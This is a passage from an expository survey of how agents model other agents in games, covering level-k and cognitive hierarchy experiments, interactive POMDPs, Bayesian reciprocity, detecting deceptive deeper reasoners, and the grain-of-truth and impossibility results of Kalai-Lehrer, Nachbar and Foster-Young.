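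In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's main experiment, 88 students played 16 such games, with a new partner each time and no feedback. Of these students, 43 made exactly the guess prescribed by a single rule in at least seven games: 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched equilibrium. None matched the rule of deleting dominated guesses. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, since each game allowed hundreds of different guesses. The other 45 students were harder to classify. A stricter statistical analysis left 33 of the 88 unclassified, even with records of which ranges and multiples each student had looked up.

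Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, tried to make level-k reasoning as easy as possible. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. In equilibrium, players randomize so that every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. The choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv were quite different from this equilibrium.

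| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

About three quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, and most of these later explained their reasoning step by step. Those who asked for less usually said they were guessing. Against this group, the best request was 17, which was worth 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average. To check whether students stopped at level 3 because each step costs a shekel, Arad and Rubinstein had 53 students play a version in which every number below 20 paid the same 17 shekels before any bonus, and 84% still chose a number between 17 and 20.

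These experiments used games that suit step-by-step reasoning. In *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared models on a broader set of 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, pooled from ten earlier studies. They fitted each model to some of the games and scored it by the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy did about equally well. On the pooled data, though not in every study, both beat quantal response equilibrium, in which players make noisy choices but have correct beliefs. Nash equilibrium did much worse, even with random errors added. Without those errors, it gave zero probability to some of the choices people made in 82% of the games.

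Models that combined a limited number of reasoning steps with noisy responses predicted best. A cognitive hierarchy model with noisy responses had only two parameters, the average number of steps and the precision of the responses, but it predicted better than an older noisy level-k model with five parameters.

Wright and Leyton-Brown also found less reasoning than earlier studies had. Camerer and colleagues had suggested τ = 1.5 as a default, but Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate from the pooled data was between 0.70 and 0.76. The older noisy model classed 32% of players as level 0, although many researchers assume that hardly anyone plays that way. The high figure might mean that the model is wrong about how people think, but Wright and Leyton-Brown argue for taking seriously the possibility that many people don't reason strategically at all.

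### When equals meet

In both models, every strategic player believes that nobody else reasons as far as it does, so when two players at the same level meet, both are wrong. Two level-3 players in the 11–20 game each ask for 17, expecting the other to ask for 18. Neither gets the bonus, and each gets 17 shekels when it could have had 20 for certain. Two copies of a program that always reasons at level 3 would make this mistake every time they met.

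Camerer and colleagues defend the assumption as a description of people, who are often overconfident about their relative skill. They also tried letting players recognise that others might be at their own level, but the model fit worse across five data sets. This change would also bring back part of the problem the model was meant to avoid, because players at the same level would need beliefs consistent with one another's choices. They concede that some recognition of equals would help in three games from an earlier study, where many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps leads to.

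This defence gives an agent no reason to hold the false belief itself. How much the belief harms the agent's results depends on who the others are. In Nagel's two-thirds groups, the best first guess was about 25, so a level-2 player did well despite being wrong about everyone else. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-4 player guesses 22.8 when 22.3 would be best. The error matters much more in a population of near-identical agents, because most of the others reason at the agent's own level, where the rule assumes there is nobody else.

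### Where the reasoning starts

Changing the anchor can reverse the predictions. In matching pennies, if level 0 shows heads, a matcher shows heads at level 1, tails at levels 2 and 3, and heads again at level 4. If level 0 shows tails, all these choices flip. If level 0 chooses at random, players at every level are indifferent and toss a fair coin, as in equilibrium. A researcher who is free to pick both the anchor and the levels can therefore explain a lot of behaviour after the fact.

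Models of this kind can fail when their assumptions about level 0 are tested, as they did in hide-and-seek games. In these games, one player hides in one of several labelled places, and the other wins by choosing the same place. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained how people play by assuming that level 0 favours the places that stand out most. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which places stand out to people, and the model failed with every measure. A modified version, in which players choose the place that stands out when their payoffs are equal, fitted hide-and-seek well but didn't fit a related game in which players try to avoid choosing the same place.

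One reply is to fix the anchor in advance. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assumed a uniformly random level 0 throughout. A wrong anchor would be unlikely to produce as many exact matches as they found. Nagel checked whether people might start from 100, as the elimination argument does. But when the target is four thirds of the average, every step of reasoning from 100 gives 100 again, so starting there doesn't explain the clusters of guesses she saw below 100.

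Arad and Rubinstein instead chose a game in which the anchor hardly matters. Asking for 19 is the best response if the other player is most likely to ask for 20, and also if the other player chooses completely at random. Such a game works well for an experiment, but an agent can't choose which games it plays. When actions have meaningful names, as in hide-and-seek, the agent needs evidence about what its opponent finds salient, much as it would to find one of Schelling's focal points.

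### Whether a player has a level

*On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested whether a person's level carries over from one game to another, as it should if it measures how deeply they can reason. Participants played four games about undercutting an opponent and six of the guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford. Their levels were fairly consistent across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. Georganas and colleagues found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families. Even knowing which of two people had the higher level in the undercutting games didn't help predict which would have the higher level in the guessing games. Quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence also mostly failed to predict levels.

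Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs of one guessing game so that a single guess was best whatever the partner did. Overall behaviour hardly changed, and very few people chose that guess, which casts doubt on whether people in the guessing games were best-responding at all.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers ran the experiments. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and made people pass a test on calculating best responses, both their own and their partners'. Georganas and colleagues did neither, and far fewer of their participants matched a level exactly. They suggest that people have several rules of thumb and that the training may have prompted more of them to reason a fixed number of steps ahead. Other data give some evidence that people's levels are stable. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that in a set of 22 games, people's average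 level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second.

Defenders can also say that a person's level was never meant to be a fixed trait. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for many groups playing guessing games, and got 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The estimate roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4. They suggest that people weigh the benefit of another step against the effort it takes. A person's level may also reflect beliefs about others. Arad and Rubinstein infer that their students stopped at level 3 because they didn't expect anyone else to go beyond level 2, but add that this may itself come from a basic limit on how people reason about one another's thoughts.

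This makes the changes less puzzling, but it helps with prediction only if one can say when a level will change. Georganas and colleagues looked for such a pattern by having people play against whoever had scored highest on the quizzes. Some changed their strategy against this stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would. An agent using level-k therefore needs new evidence about its opponent in each new kind of game, and actions alone are ambiguous. Someone who asks for 19 shekels may be unable to reason further, or may expect the other player to ask for 20. The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure how deeply language models reason.

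## Keeping nested models of other agents

Before the game starts, a level-k player decides how deeply its opponent reasons. In a game of many moves, an agent can instead begin with several candidate models of its opponent, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as it watches the opponent play. Some candidates may contain a model of the agent itself, so their predictions depend on what the agent has done.

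### The recursive modelling method

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, describe a method they first developed to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor. The agent starts with its own payoff table. To predict another agent, it writes down the table it thinks that agent faces, then the tables it thinks that agent attributes to others, and so on. If it is unsure about a table, it lists alternatives and gives each a probability. When it has no knowledge to build a further level, it treats every action at that point as equally likely, then works back up to its own choice.

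In their example, two robots survey a hazardous site from a low point, where the data are worth 2, or a high point, where they are worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either collects. Travel to the low point subtracts 1 from the first robot's payoff and 2 from the second's, while travel to the high point subtracts 2 from the first's and 1 from the second's. Trees probably hide the high point from the second robot, and the first robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the second being able to see through them. The first robot has no information about how the second models it, so it assumes that the second expects it to choose at random.

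If the second robot can't see the high point, it expects 0 from going to the low point and 1 from staying put, so it stays. If it can see the high point, it expects 3.67 from going there, which is its best option. The first robot therefore predicts that the second robot will stay put with probability 0.9 and go to the high point with probability 0.1. The first robot's expected payoffs are 1.4 from the low point, 2 from the high point and 0.4 from staying, so it goes to the high point. It would choose the low point if it thought the second robot had more than a one in four chance of seeing through the trees.

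This method is close to level-k reasoning with a random level 0, but the depth of reasoning depends on what the agent knows and can differ between candidate models. It picks a single action and has no procedure for learning from the other agent's moves.

### States that include the other agent

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) added that procedure in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. They started from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of planning for an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions based on their expected payoff over time. An ordinary POMDP can represent another agent only as noise with fixed probabilities.

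In an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, each state combines a physical state s with a model of the other agent. The model can be simple, such as a fixed probability for each action. It can also be a type θ, which consists of the other agent's current belief, its payoffs, its possible actions and what it can observe. One can use a type to calculate what a rational agent would do. Neither agent can see the other's model or change it directly, so an agent can influence the other's beliefs only through what the other observes.

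Suppose agent i acts and then observes o_i. Its new probability for state s′ and type θ′ is

b′(s′, θ′) = β Σ_{s,θ} b(s, θ) Σ_{a_j} P(a_j | θ) T(s, a, s′) O_i(s′, a, o_i) Σ_{o_j} O_j(s′, a, o_j) τ(θ, a_j, o_j, θ′),

where a_j is the other agent's action and a is the pair of actions. The agent goes through every earlier combination of state and type, starting from the probability b that it gave each one. For each action the other agent might have taken, it multiplies by three probabilities: that this type would take that action (P), that the two actions would turn s into s′ (T), and that the agent would then observe what it did (O_i).

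The last sum accounts for the other agent's own learning by giving the probability that this agent observed something (O_j) that would change its old belief into the one in θ′. The term τ is 1 if an observation would have that effect and 0 otherwise. The factor β rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Updating a nested belief

The calculation is short for a repeated prisoner's dilemma because both moves are visible and there is no hidden physical state. Suppose an agent believes its opponent is equally likely to be a defector or a reciprocator. A defector tries to defect in every round, while a reciprocator tries to cooperate whenever it believes the agent is at least 50% likely to be cooperative. The reciprocator's initial estimate is exactly 50%. Each type plays the opposite of the move it intends 10% of the time. The reciprocator models the agent as either cooperative, in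 which case it cooperates 90% of the time, or uncooperative, in which case it cooperates 10% of the time.

In round 1, the agent defects and the opponent cooperates. A reciprocator would cooperate with probability 0.9 and a defector with probability 0.1, so the probability that the opponent is a reciprocator rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The agent also works out that a reciprocator, having seen a defection, would now think the agent only 10% likely to be cooperative, so it would try to defect next.

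In round 2, the agent cooperates and the opponent defects. Both types would defect here with probability 0.9, so the agent learns nothing about the opponent's type from this move. But if the opponent is a reciprocator, it has seen the agent cooperate, and its belief returns to 0.5.

| After | Agent's move | Opponent's move | Probability that the opponent is a reciprocator | Reciprocator's belief that the agent is cooperative |
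|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Round 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Round 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The agent now expects cooperation in round 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without the last column, it would have assumed that a reciprocator always tries to cooperate. It would then have taken the defection in round 2 as evidence of a defector and lowered its probability for a reciprocator to 0.5.

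The nested belief also helps the agent plan to rebuild its opponent's trust and then exploit it. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating in round 2 lowers the agent's payoff by 1.1 on average. If round 3 is the last, the agent can then defect against an opponent that will probably cooperate, which earns 2.88 more than if it had defected in both rounds.

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, the hidden state is which of two doors has a tiger behind it. The payoff is −100 for opening that door and 10 for opening the other. In each round, an agent can open a door or listen for a growl. Listening has a payoff of −1, and the agent hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again for the next round, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Suppose neither agent knows where the tiger is, both listen, and the first hears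 a growl on the left. It can't tell what the other heard, but the probability that both heard the growl on the same side is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

In a three-round version, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi started the agent with no information about the other agent's beliefs. After one round of listening, it assigned a probability of 0.966 to the other agent listening again. A POMDP that treated the other agent as noise kept this probability at 0.8 throughout, and its plans had lower expected payoffs.

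### What deeper nesting costs

If each agent's beliefs include the other's beliefs without end, no program can finish updating them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models up from level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, and each higher level can include models from all the levels below it.

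With M models at each level, solving the problem for an agent at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Even one POMDP is hard to solve. In the tiger game, an agent can make six different observations after each move, since it can also hear doors creak. A three-round plan must choose one of three actions in each of 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 situations, which gives more than 10²⁰ possible plans. Some algorithms avoid checking every plan, but there is strong evidence that no algorithm is efficient in general, and with an unlimited number of rounds no algorithm can solve every case.

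*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the agent's belief by a limited number of samples, each with a physical state and a model of the other agent. It samples the beliefs inside those models in the same way. Beliefs then take less memory to store and less computation to update, but the number of possible plans stays the same. The sampled belief also assigns probability zero to any possibility that no sample contains.

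### Inferring whether others share one's aims

Another way to save work is to assume that both agents have seen the same events and know that they have. The agent can then use the conclusions an outside observer would draw from those events, instead of keeping a separate model of what the other believes about it. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*.

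It tries to infer what others value. They might be selfish, value everyone's payoff equally, or be Bayesian Reciprocators too. The agent maximises

U_i = R_i + Σ_j B_ij R_j,

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is another agent's payoff, and B_ij is the probability that the other agent is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. Suppose it can pay 1 to give someone else 3. Giving is worth 3B − 1, so it gives when B is above 1/3. It starts with B at 1/2 and is therefore generous to strangers. If the other agent then refuses to give, B falls, but much less if the Reciprocator had itself just refused, because the other may only be reciprocating.

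Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten, in which more successful types tended to spread. Every interaction was a new game with different payoffs and options. Against selfish and altruistic agents, the Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs met for at least three rounds. In nine-round interactions, it still did better than selfish agents when almost 30% of actions were mistakes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies, it was the most common type under nearly all the conditions they tried. The other cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were mistakes. The Reciprocator coped with two to three times that rate because it weighs each defection against everything it has seen.

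However, assuming that observations are shared makes agents vulnerable to observation errors. When agents met only once and had to judge each other by watching others play, selfish agents won as soon as 7.5% of observations were wrong, because agents that had seen different things still assumed that they agreed.

These results depend on the Bayesian Reciprocator's preferences and prior as well as on good inference. It cares about the payoffs of agents like itself, whereas a selfish agent could use the same inferences to decide when to exploit a partner. Its prior included every type of agent in the tournament, so it never faced an opponent it hadn't considered.

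### Detecting a deeper reasoner

An agent with a finite number of levels can't correctly model an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an opponent can exploit this limit in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and neither gets anything if the receiver rejects it.

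The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer that starts low and offers more after a rejection. It rejects a bargainer's low offers to get higher ones, but accepts anything from a random sender, since rejecting wouldn't affect later offers. A deeper sender that can simulate this reasoning begins with a high offer, which a bargainer would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low offers don't correct the receiver's mistake. On average, the deeper sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

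Alon and colleagues have the receiver run two checks on each type of sender it considers. First, it simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type, compresses them with gzip, and tests whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to look random. Second, it tests whether its total earnings are within the range it would expect from that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for good. Once it has ruled out every type, it rejects all further offers, even though this costs it money. In zero-sum games, it switches to a minimax strategy instead.

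The receiver never has to work out what the sender is doing. A deeper sender can also simulate the checks, so it can predict that greedy offers will end the game. In the simulations, senders that could profit from small shares still posed as random senders, but they made more varied and generous offers, and the gap in earnings narrowed. Senders that needed at least half the money took part only when the checks were lenient.

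Choosing how strict to make the checks is difficult. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, with 50 runs each. Under strict settings, the receiver often mistook truly random senders for deceivers and turned down money it should have taken. Against a deceptive sender that could profit from small shares, the receiver earned less than half as much under some settings as it did with no checks. The receiver also knew every simple type it might meet, so a sender that failed all the checks had to be a deeper reasoner. Outside a simulation, such a sender could also be a simple type that the designer had left out.

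### Opponents outside the set

Without such a check, an agent can become almost certain of something false. Suppose the agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and considers only two types of opponent, defectors and reciprocators, but its opponent tosses a fair coin each round. Each cooperation by the opponent multiplies the odds that it is a reciprocator by 9, and each defection divides them by 9. After 100 rounds, the numbers of cooperations and defections typically differ by about 8, so the agent puts the odds at about 9⁸, or 43 million to one, in favour of one of two wrong types.

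This happens because Bayes's rule only compares the candidates with one another. It raises the probability of whichever fits best, even if they all fit badly. A reciprocator would defect about 10 times in 100 rounds and a defector about 90 times, so an opponent that defects about 50 times is very unlikely to be either. A check like Alon and colleagues' could detect this, but the agent still wouldn't know what it is facing or how best to respond.

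Adding more candidates helps only if one of them matches the opponent, since Bayesian prediction generally relies on the prior giving some probability to what the others do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that agents could learn new types as they go. But an agent with a finite number of levels can always meet an opponent that reasons one level deeper, and removing the limit on levels would bring back the endless regress. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to the halting problem, which is unsolvable because no program can decide for every program whether it will stop.

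## Learning to predict others by Bayes's rule, and where it fails

The agent that faced a coin-tosser became almost certain of a wrong type because its prior left out the right one. Suppose it had instead given a coin-tosser one chance in a thousand and split the rest equally between defectors and reciprocators. After 54 cooperations and 46 defections, it would have favoured the coin-tosser by more than 10¹⁵ to one. Game theorists say that a prior contains a grain of truth when it gives some positive probability, however small, to what the others actually do.

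In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who best-respond to their beliefs will approach equilibrium play if their priors contain a grain of truth. Much of the later work is about how players could come to have such priors unless they were already close to an equilibrium.

### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

The theorem is about players who repeat the same game forever, discount later payoffs and see one another's actions after every round. Each player knows its own payoffs but need not know the others' payoffs or whether they are rational. It starts with a prior over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes's rule, and plays a best response to its beliefs. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, each learns to predict the course of play. For any epsilon above 0, there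 is also a round after which play closely resembles that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The proof first shows that each player's beliefs merge with the truth. Suppose a player's prior gives probability 0.01 to the deterministic strategy that its opponent is in fact following. Before each round, the player forecasts the opponent's next move from its current beliefs. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the opponent's actual moves yields the probability that its prior gave to the whole record of those moves. This product never falls below 0.01, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. The player can therefore give the actual move a probability of one half or less in at most six rounds, since 0.5⁷ is below 0.01, and a probability of 0.9 or less in at most 43.

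If the opponent randomises, the player can't learn to foresee its moves, but the forecasts still approach the probabilities the opponent is using. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that this result generalises a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins and needs slightly less than a grain of truth. The player only has to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies in use, including events in the infinite future.

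In the rest of the proof, each player best-responds to forecasts that are nearly correct. This resembles an equilibrium, except that the forecasts are correct only about what happens, not about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, a player whose partner has always cooperated may still be wrong about whether the partner is playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

Kalai and Lehrer get around this by constructing an equilibrium. In the two-player case, they change the players' strategies only after histories that never occur, so that each player's strategy matches what the other expects after those histories. These changes barely affect the actual course of play, and each strategy is now an approximate best response to the other. The players therefore behave as they would in an equilibrium, even if their own strategies don't form one.

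Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in detail. Both players follow some version of grim trigger. All but one of the versions start to defect in a set round, different for each, even if nobody has defected before. The remaining version never defects first. Once anyone has defected, a player knows that its partner will defect forever, so it does the same. Until then, it only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. Its best response is therefore also a version of grim trigger, whatever its prior. For instance, with the payoffs used earlier and γ = 0.6, a player that is sure its partner will first defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9.

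If both priors give every version positive probability, both contain a grain of truth. The players then either cooperate forever or reach a round after which both always defect.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

This example works because the set of strategies contains the best responses to every prior over the set. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out that just adding tit-for-tat to the set breaks this property.

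Suppose a player believes that its partner follows tit-for-tat with probability 0.9 and grim trigger with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.6, cooperating forever is worth 7.5, but the player can do better by defecting in round 1, cooperating in round 2 and defecting in round 3. If the partner cooperates in round 3, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player keeps alternating. If the partner defects, it must be playing grim trigger, and the player defects from then on. This plan, which is neither tit-for-tat nor any version of grim trigger, is worth 0.9 × 7.81 + 0.1 × 5.9 = 7.62.

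The partner must now give this plan some probability too, or its prior will lack a grain of truth. But adding the plan can change the partner's best response into a strategy that the first player hasn't considered. The first player then has to add that strategy, which can change its best response again. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

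The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the computer scientist Marcus Hutter with posing it in 2009. Very small sets can meet the condition easily. For example, a set containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium meets it, but leaves the players nothing to learn.

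Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because no player can learn to predict them all. Nachbar gives a short proof. Whatever method a player uses to forecast an opponent's next move in a game with two actions, heads and tails, the opponent could play heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise. This is a legitimate strategy because the forecast, and so the opponent's choice, depends only on the history of play. Against it, the forecast probability of heads is wrong by at least one half in every round.

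The proof assumes nothing about how the method works, so it applies to every prior and every non-Bayesian forecasting rule. So no player can predict every strategy. The difficulty is to ensure that the strategies a player can't predict are ones its opponent won't use, without knowing in advance how the opponent will play.

### A cautious prior and a best response

Nachbar asks whether cautious players could learn to predict their opponents. He supposes that each player regards some strategies as conventional. A player chooses a conventional strategy if one is a best response to its beliefs, and otherwise chooses an unconventional best response. A cautious player should be able to learn to predict any opponent who uses a conventional strategy.

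If the conventional set could be anything, one could choose it to consist of a single equilibrium and assume the problem away. Nachbar therefore requires the set to be neutral, which means it must meet five conditions. The set can't depend on the payoffs. It must treat the two players alike, and it must treat actions alike whatever their names. It must contain trivial variants of each of its strategies, such as one that plays tails wherever the original plays heads. Giving a player more actions must not shrink that player's set. Finally, for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy that always picks one of the actions the original might have picked.

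Most sets of strategies defined by a limit on complexity are neutral. Examples are the strategies that don't depend on history, those that depend on only a fixed number of past rounds, and those that a finite computer program can carry out.

Nachbar's theorem is that, with any neutral set, no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every conventional opponent and also have a conventional best response. It applies if neither player has a weakly dominant action (one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does) and the players care little enough about the future. In many games, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, it applies however patient the players are.

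Matching pennies illustrates the argument. Suppose the matcher has a conventional deterministic strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. By neutrality, the mismatcher has a conventional strategy that predicts the matcher's action after each history and plays the opposite. If the mismatcher uses it, the matcher loses 1 in every round. A matcher that can predict every conventional opponent will eventually foresee these losses and recognize that tossing a coin would raise its expected payoff to 0. Its original strategy was therefore not a best response.

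Randomising doesn't help the matcher here. If a randomised strategy is a best response to some belief, so is every deterministic strategy that uses only actions the randomised strategy might play. At least one of these deterministic strategies is conventional, and the argument above already rules it out.

Nachbar considers three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. Each player assigns positive probability to all three, so it can learn to predict any of them. But none of the three is a best response, because none uses what the player learns. A matcher that has seen heads in round 1 knows that its opponent is either always showing heads or tossing a coin, so heads is now its best choice.

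One best response for the matcher is to copy the mismatcher's first move forever, and one for the mismatcher is to show the opposite of the matcher's first move forever. Suppose both start with heads. From round 2 onwards, the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails, so the matcher loses every time. After seeing one head followed by tails, the matcher is certain that it faces a fair coin, which gives it no reason to change its move. Its prior contains no other strategy that fits these moves, so it would remain certain even after 20 tails in a row, which a fair coin produces about once in a million attempts. Whatever the opening moves, the player that wins round 1 loses every later round.

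Adding more strategies to the set doesn't remove the problem. Players who can predict opponents that remember one round need a strategy with a longer memory to make full use of those predictions, and the same happens with any other limit. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) describes players with such beliefs as certain that they are more sophisticated than their opponents. Level-k players make the same mistake by assumption, but here it comes from trying to be open-minded.

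The later paper also shows that the conflict remains when players settle for approximate best responses, even if they randomise. Its proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin, an opposing strategy that a player can't learn to predict without also learning that its own strategy is clearly worse than some alternative. If every conventional strategy has a conventional evil twin, no player can both predict all conventional opponents and have a conventional strategy that is close to optimal.

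This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma if players are impatient. Defecting is then a best response to any belief, and always defecting is about as simple as a strategy can be.

Nachbar's theorem rules out any guarantee, based only on caution and best response, that players will predict each other and reach an equilibrium. They may still happen to do so, and Nachbar doesn't claim that failure is likely. For a guarantee, players would need priors that already favour certain strategies for reasons to do with the equilibrium, so some of the coordination would have to come before the game begins.

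One could also question neutrality. Nachbar concedes that a prudent player might use the payoffs to decide what to expect, although he considers a set that ignores them a natural benchmark. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class that does contain a grain of truth. This is possible partly because the class may leave out deterministic best responses that neutrality would require.

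### Private payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies a player should be able to predict. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young don't restrict the players' priors or even assume that the players use Bayes's rule. They assume instead that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome.

In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for small prizes. If both coins show heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows how much they like the prizes but not how much the other does.

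Suppose first that the players care only about the current day. As in ordinary matching pennies, they can't both predict well unless at least one of them randomises. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff.

A simplified version shows how unlikely that is. The matcher's payoffs are all 1 or −1 as before, except that matching on heads is worth 1 + w, where w is a small number that only the matcher knows. If the matcher forecasts heads with probability p, it expects p(1 + w) − (1 − p) from heads and 1 − 2p from tails. These expected payoffs are equal only when w = 2/p − 4. If p is 0.499, for example, w must be exactly 2/0.499 − 4, or about 0.008016. At any other value of w, however close, the matcher strictly prefers one side of the coin.

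The matcher forecasts from the history of play, and after t rounds there are only 4ᵗ possible histories. All the forecasts it might ever make can therefore be listed, even over an infinite game, and each would leave the matcher indifferent at a single value of w. If w comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals any of these values is zero. The same is true of the mismatcher, so neither player ever randomises, and at least one of them makes a bad forecast in every round.

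Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they may accept a worse payoff now to influence later rounds. Foster and Young argue by contradiction. If both players learned to predict, they would reach a history after which both forecast almost perfectly for many rounds. Each could secure about 0 by tossing a coin, and since one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, neither could expect much more than 0. Both would then have to randomise in all these rounds, because if one didn't, the other could predict its move and win. But staying indifferent for that long again requires exact payoff values, which have probability zero.

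The full theorem covers any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a random amount, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. They then play the game repeatedly forever and see all actions. After every history, each player exactly maximises its expected discounted payoff given its forecasts. Discount factors can take any value below 1, and each player can use any forecasting rule based only on observed actions.

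If λ is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between its forecasts and the probabilities its opponent is using goes to zero, so it can still make bad forecasts as long as they become rare. Foster and Young measure closeness to equilibrium in a similar way.

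The result also extends to any game with finitely many players and actions, if normally distributed errors change its payoffs. These errors can be any size, so they may turn the game into one where prediction fails. In this version, though, the probability of failure is only guaranteed to be positive and could be very small.

### What the results leave open

An outside observer might not notice that the players are failing to predict each other, because their average behaviour can still resemble an equilibrium, as Foster and Young point out. Under fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves, each side of the coin comes up about half the time in the long run. An observer who only counted heads and tails would conclude that the players were tossing fair coins. Nachbar notes that the order of the moves typically contains patterns that real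 coin tosses would lack, so checking the order would usually reveal the difference.

A player's forecasts can also be right on average over the opponents it might have met. Suppose that, given what the matcher has seen, half of the mismatcher's possible payoffs would lead it to show heads and half would lead it to show tails. The matcher's best forecast is then one half, even though the actual mismatcher is certain to show one particular side. Foster and Young accept that such forecasts approach an equilibrium, but count them as failures because they are far from what the actual opponent does. Nachbar suggests that this standard can be too strict in games with private payoffs. If so, Foster and Young's theorem shows how little an opponent's actions reveal about its payoffs, and a player can fail their test without reasoning badly.

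Exact maximisation also matters more here than in Nachbar's theorem. In the simplified example, a matcher with w = 0.008 and a forecast of 0.499 would lose almost nothing by tossing a coin, but Foster and Young's assumptions rule this out. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, cites a 2015 result by Noguchi that players approach an approximate equilibrium in games with perturbed payoffs if they choose nearly optimal actions and their choices change smoothly with their expected payoffs. The result also assumes carefully chosen priors and a limit on complexity.

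Norman himself objects to Nachbar's requirement that players be able to predict every conventional opponent. He argues that to reach an equilibrium, players need to be able to predict only the play that results when both choose well. In his example, both players get 2 if the first shows heads and the second shows tails, 1 if they do the reverse, and nothing if the coins match. The evil twin of a player who always shows heads also always shows heads. But the twin also gets nothing when the coins match, so a player learning to predict rational opponents can safely ignore it.

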